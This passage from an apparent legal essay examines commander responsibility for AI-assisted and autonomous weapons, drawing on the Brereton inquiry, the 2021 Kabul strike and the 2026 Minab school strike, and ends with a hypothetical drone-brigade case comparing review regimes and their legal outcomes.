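Another remedy is to punish commanders for wilful blindness, which means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Fellmeth and Crawford argue that Additional Protocol I does not excuse such commanders. They criticise Mettraux for a reading that would excuse wilful blindness and even a total neglect of supervision. A rule against wilful blindness would apply to a commander who switches off the cameras after the first burnt tractor, but not to one who chose a silent drone before there was anything to suspect.

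Mandatory logging, as in the bills before the US Congress, means that commanders can't choose whether to keep logs. A missing log is then a breach in itself, which is easy to prove and which a superior can punish before anyone has died. But commanders will ask for exceptions so that their drones can keep radio silence, and some will really need them. The rule could still require that records be retrieved from every drone that lands.

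Mandatory logging also worsens the opposite problem, of holding commanders answerable for too much information. The brigade would have to store 3.65 million classifications a year, and if "available" were read literally, the commander would be answerable for all of them. Some commanders would respond by reviewing the records that protect them in court instead of those most likely to reveal a fault.

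A workable compromise would combine the logging rule with a minimum review that headquarters sets for each type of weapon. For the brigade, that might mean checking a picture of every attack and a random sample of labels. Skipping this review would be a disciplinary offence. A commander who completed it would have a strong defence against the charge of ignoring everything else on the server, unless something specific, such as a doctor's telephone call, had given a reason to look further. Headquarters might set the minimum too low, so somebody should test whether the review catches planted mistakes.

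### How inquiries have treated commanders

Three recent inquiries show how armed forces judge commanders in practice. People chose the targets in all three, and none concerns a fully autonomous weapon.

The Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, led by the judge and reserve general Paul Brereton, reported in November 2020. It found credible information that soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. It placed most of the blame on patrol commanders, usually sergeants or corporals, and found no evidence that the officers above them had known of the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them. It still considered those officers morally responsible for what happened under their command.

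Part of the explanation is that Australian law requires a commander to have known of the crimes or to have been reckless about them. Fellmeth and Crawford note that the Australian provision does not exactly match Article 28, and they call the decision not to investigate commanders further "troubling". The officers had also received false information. Some soldiers had placed weapons beside the bodies of people they had killed and photographed them, so the official record showed armed enemies. A drone operator could falsify the record just as effectively by entering "armoured vehicle destroyed" after a strike that burnt a tractor.

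The consequences for commanders were administrative. In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, withdrew medals from a small number of officers who had held command at the time. He did not need proof that any of them had known of a crime.

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children. The United States called it a "tragic mistake" (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The crew had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing it carried a bomb. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors of execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

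Said found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but told reporters that a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice. That is a fair warning about hindsight, but a weaker excuse for the system as a whole, because someone could have been assigned to look for children. Said himself recommended putting a person in the room to challenge the assumptions of those planning a strike.

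In earlier cases, too, reviewers often blamed no one. The New York Times describes a 2015 strike on a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after a man dragged an "unknown heavy object" inside. A military review found that the object was a child, who died in the strike. Neither that review nor the reviews of several other deadly failures in the same Pentagon archive led to a finding of wrongdoing. The reviewers could establish what had happened without asking whether a commander should have prevented it.

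### The school in Minab

The third inquiry, into a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, is still secret. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) reports at least 175 deaths and cites the investigative group Bellingcat, which identified an American Tomahawk missile.

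The school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground years before the strike. Some analysts noticed this, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the unpublished Pentagon investigation. Lawfare, a website on national security law, cites a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command used this outdated data to create the target coordinates.

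O'Connor refers to "ignored warnings". The technology site The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. A court would need to know which description is right, because an officer who reads a warning and dismisses it has notice, while one whose software never displayed the note may not. In the second case, the inquiry should turn to whoever knew the systems were separate and left them that way.

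AI's role is disputed. In March, officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, the officials in Chennamkulath's account were also blaming compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These accounts are compatible, since people failed to update the record, and a process that helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours probably left less time for anyone to notice the error.

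Checking the targets would probably not have taken long. Semafor mentions a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. If a search took two minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken about 33 hours, or a day's work for four or five people. The planners could have started weeks earlier, because buildings do not move. They might not have thought of business listings without hindsight, but they didn't need hindsight to check whether an old military building was still military. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the attack almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions, which binds the United States as customary law.

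A UN fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted recklessly (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The White House rejected the findings, which are not legally binding (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). To convict a commander, a prosecutor would have to prove that person's own state of mind, and to a higher standard than "reasonable grounds".

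The Pentagon's own investigation is a type that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Dawn's *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*. A general from outside Central Command led it, but members of Congress said Central Command had held on to the report since receiving a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished on 26 November, so the public does not know how the investigators judged any commander.

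An investigation should also examine what senior leaders had encouraged. A retired service member told the legal site Just Security that the command environment will "shape what the commander deems worthy of inquiry". The site points to Hegseth's public contempt for "stupid rules of engagement". An officer who hears that from a senior leader may reasonably conclude that nobody would appreciate him reviewing an old file on a building in Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

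### An update that made the drones worse

Suppose headquarters approves a software update for the invented brigade after tests near the front. Where the brigade flies, the old version made mistakes in 1 percent of attacks, and the new one makes them in 5 percent. Over the next 12 days the drones carry out 240 attacks and burn 12 tractors by mistake, one a day. The old version would probably have burnt two or three.

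On day 3 an operator writes in the log, "They go for tractors now. That should clear the fields." On days 9 and 11 he launches drones over fields where he can see tractors and no armoured vehicles, and each time a farmer dies. These two launches are war crimes, because he knows what the drones will do. Probably no one committed a crime in the other ten burnings. The commander learns all of this on the evening of day 12.

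**No review.** In the first version of the story, the logs went to a server and nobody opened them. The commander learned what had happened when a journalist called on day 12. The first day's pictures would have shown a burning tractor, and the operator's message was on the server from day 3, six days before the first killing. Both knowledge tests are met, the notice test because the information was available, alarming and quick to read, and the should-have-known test because leaving it unread was negligent. Causation is also easy to show, since grounding the drones or removing the operator at any time in those six days would have prevented both deaths.

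**Sampled review.** Here one officer studied five of the 20 attacks each day, chosen at random. The sample missed the first 11 tractors but included the twelfth, and the commander grounded the drones that night. Each tractor had a one in four chance of selection, so the plan had a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.75^8) of catching at least one of the first eight and exposing the fault before the first killing.

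The chance of missing all 11 was only about 4 percent, so an investigator should be suspicious of the result. The officer may have opened a tractor's record without recognising it, or avoided certain files. If the list of random selections is genuine and the records confirm that none of the 11 was on it, the commander missed them by chance.

This is the hardest of the three cases. Read literally, the Čelebići appeal judgment means the commander had notice, because the other 15 records a day were available. A court that asks what a reasonable review would have revealed should probably acquit, under either test. The prosecution's best argument, especially just after an update, is that glancing at all 20 pictures would have taken so little effort. That seems a good reason to criticise the plan, but a poor reason to convict a commander who followed it, given that it had a 90 percent chance of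 success.

In the last version, the staff reviewed every attack. The brigade's rules required them to tell the commander about the first tractor on day 1, but they waited until their chart signalled on day 4. They then sent an alert with four pictures and the operator's message. The commander never opened it, because most earlier alerts had been false.

False alarms are a weak defence here, although they do wear people down and a court might consider them when sentencing. The commander could have ordered a stricter setting for the software's alerts, and this warning came from people who had attached photographs. It reached the commander five days before the first killing, so both tests are met and causation is strong. This is also the easiest case to prove, because the server recorded the delivery.

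| | No review | Sampled review | Ignored alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice test | Met | Probably not met, though a literal reading of "available" would say otherwise | Met |
| Should-have-known test | Met | Probably not met | Met |
| Would inquiry have prevented the killings? | Almost certainly | Only a fuller review would have | Almost certainly |
| Criminal outcome | Conviction likely if the other elements are present | Acquittal likely | The strongest case for conviction |
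| Disciplinary outcome | Removal from command, or a charge of neglect of duty | Advice or a mild reprimand at most | Removal from command, or a charge of neglect of duty; a reprimand for staff who reported late |
| Administrative outcome | A compulsory daily review; payments to the farmers | A look at every picture after an update; payments to the farmers | Fewer alerts, which the commander must acknowledge; payments to the farmers |

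If the operator had never understood the fault, there would be no underlying crime on which to base command responsibility, and the criminal row would probably be empty for all three commanders. The disciplinary and administrative rows would hardly change.

After the evening of day 12, the three commanders are in the same position, because each knows that an operator has killed two farmers. Any of them who fails to hand the case to the military police can be liable for that failure alone, and the prosecution would not have to show that the failure caused anything.
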